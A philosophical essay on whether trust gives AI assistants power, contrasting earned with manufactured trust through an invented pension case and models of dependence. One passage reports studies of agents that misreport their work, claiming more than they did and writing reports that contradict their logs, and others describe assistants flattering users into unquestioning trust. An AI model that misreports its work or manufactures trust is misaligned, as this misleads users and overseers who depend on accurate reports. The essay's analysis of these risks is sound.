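# Trust and power in AI systems: whether being trusted gives a system power, and how earned trust differs from manufactured trust

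## Trust, reliance, power and legitimacy defined

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Most run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. People consult assistants about symptoms, contracts and savings, and some give them access to their mail, files and accounts. Someone who takes an assistant's advice, or lets it act for her, usually cannot check everything it does. She trusts it, at least in the everyday sense, and her trust may give the assistant, or the company that runs it, some power over her.

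Does a system gain power when people choose to trust it, and if so, does their choice make that power legitimate? The natural argument for answering yes to both is that nobody forces people to use an assistant, so they have granted it any influence it gains over them. This argument depends on four assumptions: that people who use a system trust it, that they trust it by choice, that choosing to trust it gives it permission to influence them, and that this permission is enough to make its power legitimate. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and seeing where they fail requires fairly exact definitions of trust, reliance, power and legitimacy.

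### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever one thinks of its motives and even if it has none. People rely on chairs, train timetables and other people's greed. Reliance does not require certainty. A walker can rely on an old footbridge while doubting it, because there is no other way across. Trust involves something more, and most philosophical work on trust is an attempt to identify it.

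Much of that work goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which she complained that moral philosophers had hardly touched the subject. Baier imagines customers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may keep shopping there, now with suspicion, because they have nowhere else to buy food. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. The customers may rely on the fear that newly appointed security guards inspire in would-be poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, which gives him a reason to take precautions. A customer also trusts the shopkeeper if she counts on him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this does not cost him money. People usually combine this kind of trust with reliance on other motives.

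On Baier's account, trust is reliance on another person's good will. It differs from mere reliance in how we can be failed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had counted on a routine he did not keep for their sake.

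Baier draws on such cases to define trust, in what she calls a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. A person who trusts gives someone else the chance to harm her and is confident that the other will not take it. Baier adds that trust is reasonable only if there are good grounds for this confidence, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

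Her analysis has two further features that matter for AI systems. Trust normally has an object: one person trusts another with some particular thing that she cares about, such as her letters or her children. A babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, since the parents left her in charge of the child and not of the walls. And trust need not begin with a decision. Infants trust their parents without choosing to. Adults, Baier argues, cannot trust on command either: a person who hears "Trust me!" either trusts the speaker already or wants to know why she should. (She treats promises as a special case, a social invention that lets people accept an invitation to trust at will.)

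The phrase "choosing to trust" is therefore imprecise. A person can choose whether to consult an adviser, how much to hand over and whether to continue, but her confidence depends on what she has seen of the adviser and her impression of it. When people say that users choose to trust an assistant, the users are mostly choosing to use it and to act on what it produces.

Baier's distinction between trust and reliance has withstood criticism better than her claim that trusting someone means relying on their good will. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects that patients may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any particular kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits Richard Holton with the converse case, in which a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim.

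Katherine Hawley replaced the good will in Baier's account of trust with commitment. On her account, which Tallant (2017) sets out and criticises in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats Hawley's example of a worker who regularly brings too much lunch and a colleague who relies on eating the leftovers. The colleague has no complaint on a day when there are none. But if the two have started eating together, and she has described tomorrow's food and heard how much he looks forward to it, he may fairly feel betrayed when she arrives with nothing. For Hawley, a person is trustworthy if she acts as she is committed to act, whatever her motives, and the commitment may be unspoken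 or come with a job.

Tallant argues that one person can trust another without relying on them. In his example, Ethel needs someone to water her plants while she is away. Alice promises to do it, but Ethel asks Alistair instead, because he has had a hard time lately and the errand will get him out of the house. Ethel trusts Alice but does not rely on her. Tallant therefore counts as trust the belief that one could rely on the person if the need arose, and Kelsall goes further and defines trust without any actual reliance. This is a small point for the theory of trust, but it has some importance for power, because a person can trust an assistant she has never opened, and that trust gives the assistant no power until she acts on it.

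C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* departs more radically, starting from what climbers and runners say about ropes and ground. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, because she has to put her feet somewhere, but she tests each step. On a pavement she trusts the ground in Nguyen's sense, because she relies on it and has put the question of its reliability out of mind. This attitude is a standing disposition, so it comes in degrees and survives an occasional doubt. It also lets an outside thing work almost as part of oneself, and Nguyen thinks this explains why people feel betrayed by a rope that fails in much the way they feel betrayed by their own memory. He explicitly offers this as one form of trust alongside those that Baier and Hawley describe, not as a replacement for them. His examples include search engines and an online calendar,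 which people stop checking for errors, usually without considering whether it has good intentions.

The dispute is still open. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a basic stance that cannot be defined as reliance plus something else. For questions about AI and power, a common core definition is enough: to trust is to accept vulnerability to another party, confident that it will not let one down. Trust may also require good will, a commitment or an end to questioning. Which of these it requires, if any, determines what kinds of things one can trust, so the answer matters a great deal for machines.

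Trust in this sense is an attitude of the person who trusts. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party that makes trust in it well placed for some task or commitment. A surgeon may be trustworthy when operating but not when asked to keep a secret. Trust and trustworthiness often go together, but a party can be trusted without being trustworthy, or trustworthy without being trusted, and much of the difficulty with AI systems arises in these cases.

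### Power and legitimacy

Power is the ability to make decisions or bring about changes that affect other people's interests, whether or not anyone uses it. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) distinguishes "power to", which is what a person or group can get done, from "power over", a relation in which one party can get another to do what they otherwise would not. The paper focuses on power over others, the kind that most needs justifying. In its example, Alice works for a competitor of Bob's firm and wants the firm's secrets. She can affect Bob's life directly, for instance by breaking his arm. She can change his options, by threatening to have his arm broken unless he talks or by hacking his computer so that she receives his mail anyway. She can also change his beliefs and desires, which for Lazar includes showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Power over someone therefore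 need not involve any wrong, and an adviser who persuades with good reasons exercises it too. How much this power matters depends on its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people a single party holds it over). For example, a party that can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter but may still decide an election.

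Power over others is legitimate when it is morally permissible to hold it. Some definitions of power already include a moral verdict. *A normative aspect to power* (2008) tries out a definition on which an agent exercises power only when it compels people against their interests and without legitimate authority, so that a legitimate state compelling its citizens exercises none. On that definition all power is illegitimate, so nobody could ask whether choice makes it legitimate. It is better to establish how much power an assistant has and then ask whether it may have it. On the second question, Lazar holds in a handout on the value of explanations that anyone who exercises power has to overcome objections based on freedom, equality and collective self-determination, and that, with rare exceptions, they can do so only if they can adequately explain their decisions. Another possible answer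 to these objections is that the people affected chose the arrangement, but it cannot be the only one, since parents hold enormous power over infants who chose nothing, and hardly anyone thinks parental power illegitimate for that reason. Legitimacy also differs from acceptance, because people who believe a power is legitimate may be mistaken.

### Ana's pension

An invented case shows how these ideas differ. Ana is in her fifties and has her retirement savings with a pension provider. She asks an AI assistant whether to move them elsewhere. The assistant recommends the move, she makes it, and if the recommendation was wrong, she will lose income that she has little time to earn back. These facts are the same in every version of the case, and only how she came to follow the advice changes.

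In version A, Ana has read the results of independent tests of several assistants on the same pension questions, and she has picked one that did well. She can easily switch to another assistant or a human adviser if she starts to doubt it.

In version B she has read nothing of the kind. The assistant compliments her on her financial good sense and gives every recommendation in a completely confident tone, and after a few exchanges she stops wondering whether the answers are right. She could switch as easily as in version A, but it doesn't occur to her to do so.

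In version C, Ana's pension provider has replaced its staff with the assistant. Anyone with savings there has to go through the assistant to ask about them or move them. It is the same assistant as in version A, and she has read the same test results.

Versions A and B differ in how Ana's trust arose. In version A, she would have chosen another assistant if this one had done badly in the tests, so her trust follows the quality of the advice as far as the tests measure it. Her trust is earned, meaning that the system's actual trustworthiness causes it and that it would fall if the trustworthiness fell. In version B, her trust is manufactured, because the compliments and confident tone would have worked just as well for an assistant that gave terrible advice. The advice in version B may still be excellent, but in that case Ana has been lucky. She could not tell which kind of trust she has by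 examining her own state of mind, since in both versions she may end up with the same settled, unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes.

The assistant is equally good in versions A and C, and Ana has the same evidence for its quality, so her confidence may be equally well founded. But in version A she chose the assistant and could stop using it, whereas in version C the provider chose it for her, and she can avoid it only by giving up any say over her own savings. Whether trust is chosen or imposed is therefore separate from whether it is earned or manufactured. Ana's trust is chosen and earned in version A, and chosen and manufactured in version B. In version C it is imposed, but still earned if the tests are what convinced her. Her trust would be both imposed and manufactured if the provider replaced its staff with the flattering assistant from version B.

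Flattery may spoil a choice, in which case Ana did not choose freely in version B after all. Showing this requires an argument about what makes a choice valid, and we can't state that argument if "manufactured" already means "unchosen".

The assistant's recommendation affects a large part of Ana's future income in every version, so the power involved is considerable in degree, if narrow in scope. In versions A and B it works through her beliefs. In version C the provider has also changed her options by removing the staff. For Lazar, who holds the power depends on who controls the system. If the people who design or deploy it keep effective control, it is their tool and the power is theirs. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale beyond their control, he thinks the system itself may hold power, and he counts assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases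 of systems that exercise power over their users. Ana's assistant could fit either description, depending on how closely the company behind it can determine what it recommends about pensions.

In Version C, Ana might also find the test results unconvincing and not trust the assistant at all. She checks every figure and keeps copies of every exchange, but she still has to go through the assistant to move her money. Like Baier's customers in the shop with the poisoned food, she relies without trusting, and the assistant, or the provider that installed it, still has power over her. So power over a user can exist without her trust, and the remaining question is how much trust adds to that power.

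## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Several philosophers reject an assumption behind Ana's case, that a person can trust an assistant. They think Ana can rely on the assistant, as she relies on a lift or a calculator, but that if she says she trusts it, she is either speaking loosely or mistaken. If they are right, the argument that users have granted an assistant its power by trusting it has a basic problem, because an assistant is not the sort of thing anyone can properly trust.

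The dispute sharpened in 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under the guidelines, both the technology and the organisations that build and use it should be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the group's 52 members, called this guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

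### The argument for mere reliance

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject the argument behind this verdict, but they set it out clearly:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will towards the person who trusts it, or meets moral obligations to her.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
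3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, AI systems are not untrustworthy either. A swindler is untrustworthy because he is the kind of being who could have deserved trust. An AI system is not that kind of being, so calling it trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category mistake.

Ryan (2020) defends the argument in detail in *In AI We Trust*. He grants that AI systems can meet the conditions that the main accounts of trust share: confidence, a belief in the other party's competence, and vulnerability. Passengers in a self-driving car may be confident in it and right about its competence, and they are certainly vulnerable. But he argues that AI systems do not meet two further conditions, which concern betrayal and motive.

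Ryan says that lifts, dogs and computers can disappoint their owners but not betray them. He also uses Nancy Potter's case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on his behaviour without trusting him. Some theorists define trust as simply a rational prediction of what someone will do, a definition that AI systems meet. Ryan concludes that this definition describes reliance, because it implies that the women can trust their employer.

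Ryan then considers accounts of trust in which motives matter. If trust requires good will, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. A program may reproduce emotional reactions, but in Ryan's view it feels nothing, so nothing matters to it, including a user's trust. If trust instead requires a moral commitment, the trusted party must be something we can appropriately blame when it fails, and he argues that AI systems are not. Some philosophers reply that learning systems surprise their makers, so nobody controls them well enough to answer for them. Ryan finds this absurd in practice, because a carmaker could not escape responsibility for a crash by pointing to the car's autonomy.

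Those who argue that trust in AI is impossible usually add that it is undesirable. Durán and Pozzi (2025) rightly separate the two claims in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. They cite Joanna Bryson's fear that developers will evade liability by blaming the autonomy of their software. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, describes how this could happen. People who call a system trustworthy credit it with a moral character it cannot have. They then hold the system responsible for failures, and those who designed, deployed and audited it escape proper scrutiny. Metzinger's complaint was mainly about marketing. Times Higher Education reports that he told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay regulation.

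Whether calling AI trustworthy shifts blame is an empirical question that conceptual analysis can't answer. People call bridges and brands of car trustworthy without excusing the engineers. Freiman himself doubts that correcting the vocabulary will achieve much, since the term "trustworthy AI" is already widely used, and he urges scholars to study distrust and power instead.

### Does trust require a motive?

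One reply, like Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, rejects the first premise. Ferrario and colleagues, whose work Durán and Pozzi discuss, reach a similar position using an example from medicine. A physician first checks a diagnostic system's recommendations and forms beliefs about its accuracy. After enough good results, she stops monitoring it and relies on it without looking for more evidence. Ferrario and colleagues say she then has "simple trust" in the system, which doesn't require her to attribute any motive to it.

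Durán and Pozzi ask why mere reliance should involve monitoring. People rely on many things they never check, so trust may not begin when checking stops. Treating trust as reliance without monitoring also gives odd results for people. Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that this view implies Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped checking whether he was on time, whatever they thought of his attitude to them. It also seems possible to trust someone while still checking on him.

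Nickel's account keeps more of the moral side of trust. For Nickel, a physician trusts a system when she gives it discretion over something valuable, predicts that it will do its job, and thinks it ought to. This "ought" comes from the system's function, just as a smoke alarm ought to go off when there is smoke. If the system fails, its makers are to blame. Someone can therefore accept trust in machines and still hold companies responsible, which answers much of Ryan's worry. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves unclear whether the physician trusts the system or its makers.

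Viehoff suggests treating the question as partly a matter of choice. People say that they trust a map application or don't trust a phone battery, and instead of ruling on whether they are right, philosophers can ask what a concept of trust is for. He wants it to distinguish trust from reliance, to have explanatory power, to fit feelings such as betrayal, and to make sense of distrust. If everybody in a community understood the word in the same way, he thinks, either a broad concept that covers machines or a narrow one that excludes them would do. In actual communities, where people understand it differently, the narrow concept has a drawback that its defenders have overlooked. If people cannot trust machines, they cannot distrust them either, so a woman who says she distrusts the software that scores her benefit claim is making a category mistake.

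A defender of the narrow concept could answer that she should direct her distrust at the agency that runs the software. That is good advice if she knows which agency it is and how much of the software's behaviour it controls, but often she will know neither. Zanotti and colleagues prefer to keep both uses of the word "trust". They treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core, and they want trust in AI to cover the ethical choices people make when designing and using a system.

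### Do AI systems lack what trust requires?

Other critics agree that only agents can be trusted but argue that AI systems have enough agency to qualify. Durán and Pozzi report an argument by Starke and colleagues that starts from the Berlin key, which users cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps enforce the rule that residents lock up, Starke and colleagues credit it with minimal agency, and they think AI systems have at least as much. Chen argues that AI systems have intentionality derived from the people who build them, and Lewis and Marsh regard denying machines any agency as unjustified human exceptionalism. Nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary, however, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support responsibility.

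A better reply starts from Hawley's account, on which being trustworthy means meeting one's commitments, whatever one's motives. Ryan's paper covers only AI built for specific or limited tasks. Today's agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They state in plain words what they are going to do, and a user can compare their statements with the results. If an agent reliably did what it said it would do, its lack of feelings might not matter. Computer scientists have worked with a similar idea since the 1990s. *Empty Commitments* (2026) traces this line of research, which models commitments as social relations between software agents, with a formal life cycle.

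The same paper gives reasons to doubt that current agents meet this standard. It cites work in which agents accepted instructions about how to carry out a task and then broke them, claimed to have completed more than they had, and wrote reports that did not match the logs of their actions. The paper itself is about promises that an agent has no means of keeping. Suppose Ana's assistant tells her it will warn her if her new fund raises its charges. If nothing will start the program again when the charges change, the assistant had no way to keep that promise when it made it.

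These failures count against trusting the agents, but they don't prove the second premise. A person who keeps promising what she can't deliver is untrustworthy, which means she is the kind of being that could have been trustworthy. Whether the same holds for an agent depends on what a commitment is. If making a commitment only requires stating an intention that others can judge one's conduct by, agents already make commitments and often break them. If someone must also answer for the breach, any commitment in the assistant's message to Ana belongs to a company. This view is more plausible at present, because Ana could demand an explanation or compensation only from a company or the people in it. So the second premise still stands on accounts that tie trust to good will or responsibility.

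The first premise is weaker because it depends on which concept of trust we choose, and the way people use the word doesn't settle that. Ana's attitude to the assistant fits the common core definition of trust, and it affects what she does with her savings whatever philosophers call it. Calling it trust is reasonable as long as nobody infers that the assistant cares about her or can take the blame. Ryan would call this trust misplaced, but it can still lead someone to move a pension.

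### The model, its developer and the firm that deploys it

Perhaps people who say they trust an AI system really trust the people behind it. Margit Sutrop defends this view. Ryan applies it to eBay, arguing that users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. Durán and Pozzi object that learning systems do things their engineers could not foresee. A user may therefore be counting on behaviour that nobody at the company chose.

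At least three parties could hold power over an assistant's user: the model, the developer that trained it, and the firm that deploys it. In version C of Ana's case, suppose that the pension provider has licensed its assistant from a developer. The developer's training shapes how the model handles a question about pensions, while the provider's instructions determine which funds it may recommend and what it can do with her account. Ana's confidence comes from published tests of the assistant, and she may never have heard of the developer. Yet either company could change tomorrow's recommendation, the provider by rewriting its instructions tonight or the developer by replacing the model, so both have power over her. By Lazar's test of effective control, the system itself would hold some of this power only through behaviour that neither company can determine.

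Ana therefore trusts one party while another has power over her, which makes the power easy to overlook. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), expects this to happen often. He argues that people will treat a conversational assistant as a friend when it is a service, and that they will focus on the character they seem to be talking to and forget the corporation behind it. A user cannot tell whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because it suits her or because the hotel has paid the company. Schneier's evidence is that search engines and online shops sell placement in their results, so in 2023 his claim about assistants was a forecast based on similar businesses.

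The legal scholar María Angel, in *The Legal Life of Trust* (2026), finds the same shift in law and policy. Debates over privacy and online platforms concerned trust in organisations, which have a legal identity and can be given legal duties. In AI governance, the concern has moved to trust in the system. Audits, safety benchmarks and other evaluations reinforce this shift because they examine how a system performs, not how the institution behind it behaves. Angel grants that regulators may be able to standardise and audit trustworthiness in this technical sense, but she objects that it plays down the imbalance of power and the vulnerability that help to define a relationship of trust. When the system is the object of trust, vulnerability means exposure to errors and malfunctions, whereas when the company is the object, it also includes exposure to monopoly, manipulation and damage to democracy,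 and the power involved is economic, cultural and political as well as technical.

Metzinger observed in his article that an untrustworthy corporation or government with good, robust AI can behave unethically to greater effect, which strengthens her case. A high reliability score may therefore measure how much harm a company could do to people as well as how well its product serves them.

Ana still needs to know whether the advice is any good, and she can learn that only from tests of the assistant, since an honest provider may deploy a poor model. Angel's argument supports examining the company in addition to the system. Critics of earlier attempts to build privacy law on trust complained that these attempts legitimised corporate power. Angel builds on their complaint to direct attention to the wider system through which AI spreads, and does not simply want to hand trust back to companies.

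In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) examined a sample of more than 100 publications on AI, society and trust, most of them journal articles and government documents. Many treated the public's trust as a resource, needed so that people would use AI services and supply the data that machine learning requires. Some described a partnership or a new social contract between users and technology, although users typically know very little about the systems, while the systems keep gathering information about them. Krüger and Wilson chose their sample selectively and do not claim it is representative, so it shows that some publications discuss trust in these ways, but not how many do.

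### Legitimacy under mere reliance

If Ryan is right that people only ever rely on AI systems and never trust them, the systems still have power, as the assistant did in version C when Ana distrusted it. But the kind of justification available for that power changes.

When one person accepts another's trust, she normally takes on obligations to him, and those obligations can help make her power over him acceptable, as with a doctor's influence over a patient. If an assistant cannot accept trust, it takes on no such obligations to Ana, and any justification that appeals to her trust has to appeal to her trust in a company. The provider can't cite her confidence in the assistant's answers as evidence that she has entrusted the company with anything, because she may think the answers excellent and the provider greedy, or have no opinion of the provider at all.

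Relying on something also shows less about what a person approves of than trusting it does. Someone who crosses a doubtful footbridge has not endorsed whoever maintains it. Schneier notes that people have to entrust themselves to the local police because the town has no other force, and he expects AI to put them in the same position. People who do have alternatives may choose to rely on an assistant only because they expect it to work.

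If people can only rely on AI systems, the case for legitimacy has to rest on whether the companies answer for failures and explain decisions, and whether anyone can make them stop. Schneier accordingly wants governments to regulate the organisations that control AI, including by imposing duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Such duties would not depend on trust. If Ana's provider had secretly taken a commission on the fund its assistant recommended, she might not be justified in feeling betrayed by the software, but she would still have a complaint against the provider, even if she had never trusted it.

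## How being trusted adds to a system's power

In version C, the assistant had power over Ana even when she distrusted it. Baier writes that "trust alters power positions" and compares a person's position without a given form of trust to her position within it. We can make the same comparison for Ana. If she came to trust the assistant, she would probably stop checking its figures, and she might let it act without asking her first. It could then do things with her savings that it could not do before, even though the software had not changed.

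### Discretion

Baier starts from the fact that nobody can look after everything they value alone. People need help with their health, their children and their reputation, and anyone close enough to look after these things is also close enough to damage them. On her analysis, people trust another party with something they value when they let that party take care of it and leave it some discretion about how. The trusted party can be a person, a firm or a nation.

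Even a small errand involves discretion. A reader objected that a child sent to post a letter has none, and Baier replied that the child may find the mailbox sealed, as happened in Washington on an Inauguration Day, and have to decide whether to bring the letter home, leave it on the ledge or look for another box. Postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns had more discretion. They read Baier's mail and told her the news as they handed it over. Because they knew her plans, they could deliver to her new address without instructions, but they could also have used what they knew for blackmail.

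Discretion also makes bad conduct hard to detect. A surgeon or a plumber decides what needs doing, and the client usually can't tell an honest misjudgement from negligence. Someone who has acted badly can pass it off as a well-meant decision, keep the client's trust and do more harm. Baier thinks trust therefore brings a special vulnerability to harm that the victim has not yet noticed. More discretion makes the problem worse, because it is less clear what would count as a failure. Maintaining a relationship of trust also requires overlooking some things, and a tactful client may end up overlooking abuse.

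An AI assistant has almost no discretion if Ana tells it to move her savings to a named fund on Monday, but if she tells it to look after her pension, it chooses the fund, the date and the level of risk. If the pension has done badly a year later, Ana can see only the balance, so she can't tell whether the market fell, the assistant is poor at choosing funds, or the provider steered it towards funds that pay a commission.

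### Trust as capital

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who work on cognitive science and AI at Italy's National Research Council, base their account of what trust is worth to the party that receives it on how people decide to trust. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they argue against economists who treat trust as just an estimate of the chance that someone will perform. They give the example of a worried father who asks his son about the upbringing, character and morals of the boy accompanying his daughter, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her. People use such beliefs about a party's competence and willingness to form a degree of trust and estimate the risk. They then rely on that party if their trust is high enough for the risk they accept.

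Trust comes in degrees, but a user either hands over a task to the assistant or keeps it. A little more trust leads her to hand over the whole task if she was just below her threshold for doing so, but it doesn't change her decision if she was far from it. Because the decision depends on particular beliefs, anyone who wants to be trusted can try to influence those beliefs, by becoming more competent or by seeming so.

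Falcone and Castelfranchi later applied this account to a network of people and artificial agents in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022). Each agent in their model has goals, beliefs, plans, resources and actions it can perform. One agent objectively depends on another for a task if it lacks the ability or resources to do the task and the other has them, whether or not either knows this. It subjectively depends on the other if it believes it does. Agents act on their beliefs, so someone may turn to an incompetent helper for something she could have done herself.

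An agent that wants a task done can bargain with anyone who is able to do it and needs something from the agent. Each possible partner adds at most 1/(1 + *p*) to the agent's bargaining position, where *p* is the number of other agents that are asking for that partner's help at the same time and can offer something in return. Three partners with zero, one and three competing requests would add at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 1.75, compared with 3 if nobody else were asking.

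So far the model contains only needs and abilities, and these are not enough for an exchange. An agent that could help a hundred others gets no offers if none of them believes it would keep its promises. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore count only partners whom the others regard as both able and willing. They define an agent's trust capital for a task as the total ability and willingness that the other agents in the network credit it with. In work with Marzo, they call this relational capital, because it consists in how others regard the agent. An agent with a lot of this capital gets offers of cooperation from more parties, usually on better terms, and can use their cooperation for its own goals.

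Because this capital is made up of other people's beliefs, it can exceed what the agent's real abilities justify. An agent that discovers such a gap can close it by improving. It can also exploit its inflated reputation, counting on the others' limited ability to test its skills. The model includes several ways for an agent to increase its capital or the dependence of others:

- It can deprive them of a skill or resource, or make them believe that they lack it.
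- It can give them a new goal that they need its help to reach.
- It can make its competitors look less capable or less willing.
- It can advertise its own abilities, for instance with certificates from a third party that people already trust.

The paper offers definitions but no measurements, and its simulation had not yet been run. Its model is useful because it helps us see a kind of power that is easy to miss when we look only at Ana and her assistant. If a million savers trust an assistant's advice on funds, every fund manager needs its recommendation. The savers' trust gives the assistant, or the company that controls it, power over fund managers who never chose to deal with it and may not trust it.

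### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson thought that people misdescribe power when they treat it as something a person has. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, holds that it belongs to a relation, so that "X has power" tells us nothing until we know over whom. His theory rests on one equation:

Pab = Dba

Here Pab is the power of A over B, and Dba is the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises the more B wants what A helps B get, and falls the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Alternatives that are harder to take up reduce dependence less, so an employee who could find another job nearby depends less on her employer than one who would have to move house to get one. Emerson regards exactly how the two factors combine as an empirical question and leaves it open.

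He defines A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B does not want to do. It also extends beyond the matter that created it. For example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw him into crime.

A usually depends on B too, so B also has power over A, equal to that dependence. Emerson defines A's power advantage as the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A. Ana may need her assistant to manage most of her retirement income. If the company behind it has a million similar customers, it loses about a millionth of its business when she leaves. She therefore has almost no power over the company, even if its power over her is modest.

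Emerson lists four changes that would reduce such an imbalance. The weaker party can want the benefit less or find it somewhere else. The stronger party can come to want more of what the weaker party provides, or it can lose its own alternatives, as happens when weaker parties form a coalition. A company can do without Ana but not without all of its million customers at once. Emerson distinguishes these changes from "cost reduction," in which the weaker party adjusts her values until the demands stop hurting. If the assistant wants to read Ana's mail and she comes to think that privacy hardly matters, she will feel better about the arrangement but depend on the assistant as much as before.

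Emerson's equation does not include trust. Ana in version A could switch to another assistant in minutes, so on Emerson's account her current one has little power over her, even though it decides where her pension goes. Emerson measures how far one party can push another against her wishes, and a person who trusts her adviser rarely needs pushing. For AI systems we therefore need Baier's account as well. Trust adds power directly by giving the system discretion that nobody contests. It can also add power through dependence, if people who trust a system come to need it more or lose their alternatives.

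### From advice to dependence

Suppose Ana in version A is pleased with the advice and keeps using the assistant for several years. Her trust could give it power in five steps. She might take them in a different order or stop at any of them, and only measuring users' dependence can show how often people take all five.

Trust begins to add to a system's power through delegation. At first the assistant recommends and Ana acts. Then she lets it carry out its recommendations, and later she gives it a standing instruction to keep her pension in good order. Castelfranchi and Falcone stress that the decision to delegate is what exposes the truster to risk. However highly Ana thinks of the assistant, it can't affect her savings until she acts on its advice or lets it act for her.

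To carry out the task, the assistant needs access to Ana's pension account, and probably to the mail that contains the provider's statements. Access tends to be wider than the task requires. A program that can search her mail for pension statements can usually read her doctor's letters too. Access also tends to outlast the trust that led the user to grant it. Ana may lose interest or even confidence in the assistant and forget that it can still log in to her account.

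Meanwhile she checks less. In the first month she compared each recommendation with a newspaper's table of funds. After a year without mistakes she has stopped, and now has the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes. This saves her time, and does her no harm if the assistant is good. But the checks would also have shown her if it got worse. Her trust is now partly self-sustaining, because she no longer gathers the evidence that could reduce it.

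Deferring to the assistant about what to believe goes further than not checking its work. Ana used to judge its recommendations by her own view of how much risk she wanted. Now she asks it how much risk somebody like her should take, so it supplies the standard as well as the advice. What it tells her about inflation or her life expectancy also affects when she retires and whether she helps her daughter to buy a flat, although she never asked it about those decisions. The assistant may even give her a new want that she could hardly satisfy without it, for example by persuading her that a pension needs adjusting every week. Falcone and Castelfranchi list this as one way of creating dependence.

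Finally, Ana may lose the ability to manage without the assistant. Her alternatives, in Emerson's sense, included her own skill and the adviser she used to see, who has since retired. Once she can no longer read a pension statement confidently, leaving the assistant means finding a replacement or learning the subject again. Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, she is subjectively dependent on the assistant if she believes she couldn't manage without it, even if she could. By this point the assistant would keep considerable power over her even if she stopped trusting it. Her position would then resemble that of the distrustful Ana in version C, except that nobody imposed the assistant on her.

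### A million users

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives each of its million users ten recommendations a month, or ten million in all. After a redesign, the share that users follow without checking rises from 60 to 90 per cent. The number of unchecked decisions therefore rises from six million to nine million a month, though the system is no more capable than before.

Suppose also that one recommendation in a hundred is bad, and that users check every recommendation they do not follow blindly. Of the 100,000 bad recommendations each month, users previously followed 60,000 blindly and checked 40,000. Now they follow 90,000 blindly and check 10,000, so the harm rises by half and users have a quarter as many chances to discover it.

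These numbers measure power only roughly. Many of the recommendations will concern restaurants and films, and others will match what users would have done anyway. A count of decisions gives some indication of how widely the power reaches, but little of how much it matters to any one user. If the assistant is better than its users at choosing pensions, the increase may also do them good. The power would then be beneficial but no smaller, since whoever can change the recommendations can now change nine million decisions that nobody is checking.

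How long this power would survive misuse depends on how easily people can leave. Suppose the company starts to favour funds that pay it a commission. The share of users who notice each month equals the share of recommendations that users check, which is 40 per cent before the redesign and 10 per cent after it. Everyone who notices leaves if leaving is easy, but only one in ten does if leaving is hard, perhaps because they would lose years of records. Nobody new joins, and those who stay keep their habits.

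| Share followed unchecked | Unchecked decisions a month at the start | After six months, if leaving is easy | After six months, if leaving is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 6 million | 0.3 million | 4.7 million |
| 90 per cent | 9 million | 4.8 million | 8.5 million |

When users still check a good deal, easy exit eliminates almost all of the company's power within half a year. When they check little, more than half of that power remains, because most users don't know they have a reason to leave. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn of a problem only through their own checks. A journalist or regulator who tested the assistant could inform all million users in a day, and easy exit would then protect trusting users almost as well as those who check more.

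### Can trust add power if users can withdraw it?

Someone might object that freely given trust adds no power as long as users can take it back. Ana chose the assistant, and she can overrule it or dismiss it tomorrow. On this view, the power is still hers because the assistant has only as much influence as she allows.

The objection is partly right. If Ana can leave easily, the assistant cannot push her far against her wishes, as Emerson's equation implies. The threat of losing customers may also keep a company honest even if nobody leaves. But the objection fails as a general claim, because people can hand over power now and still be able to withdraw it later. Parents can dismiss a babysitter whenever they like, but she has a great deal of power over their child until they get home. Some decisions also can't be undone. If the assistant moves Ana's pension into a bad fund on Monday and she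 dismisses the assistant on Friday, she may regain authority over the account without recovering the money.

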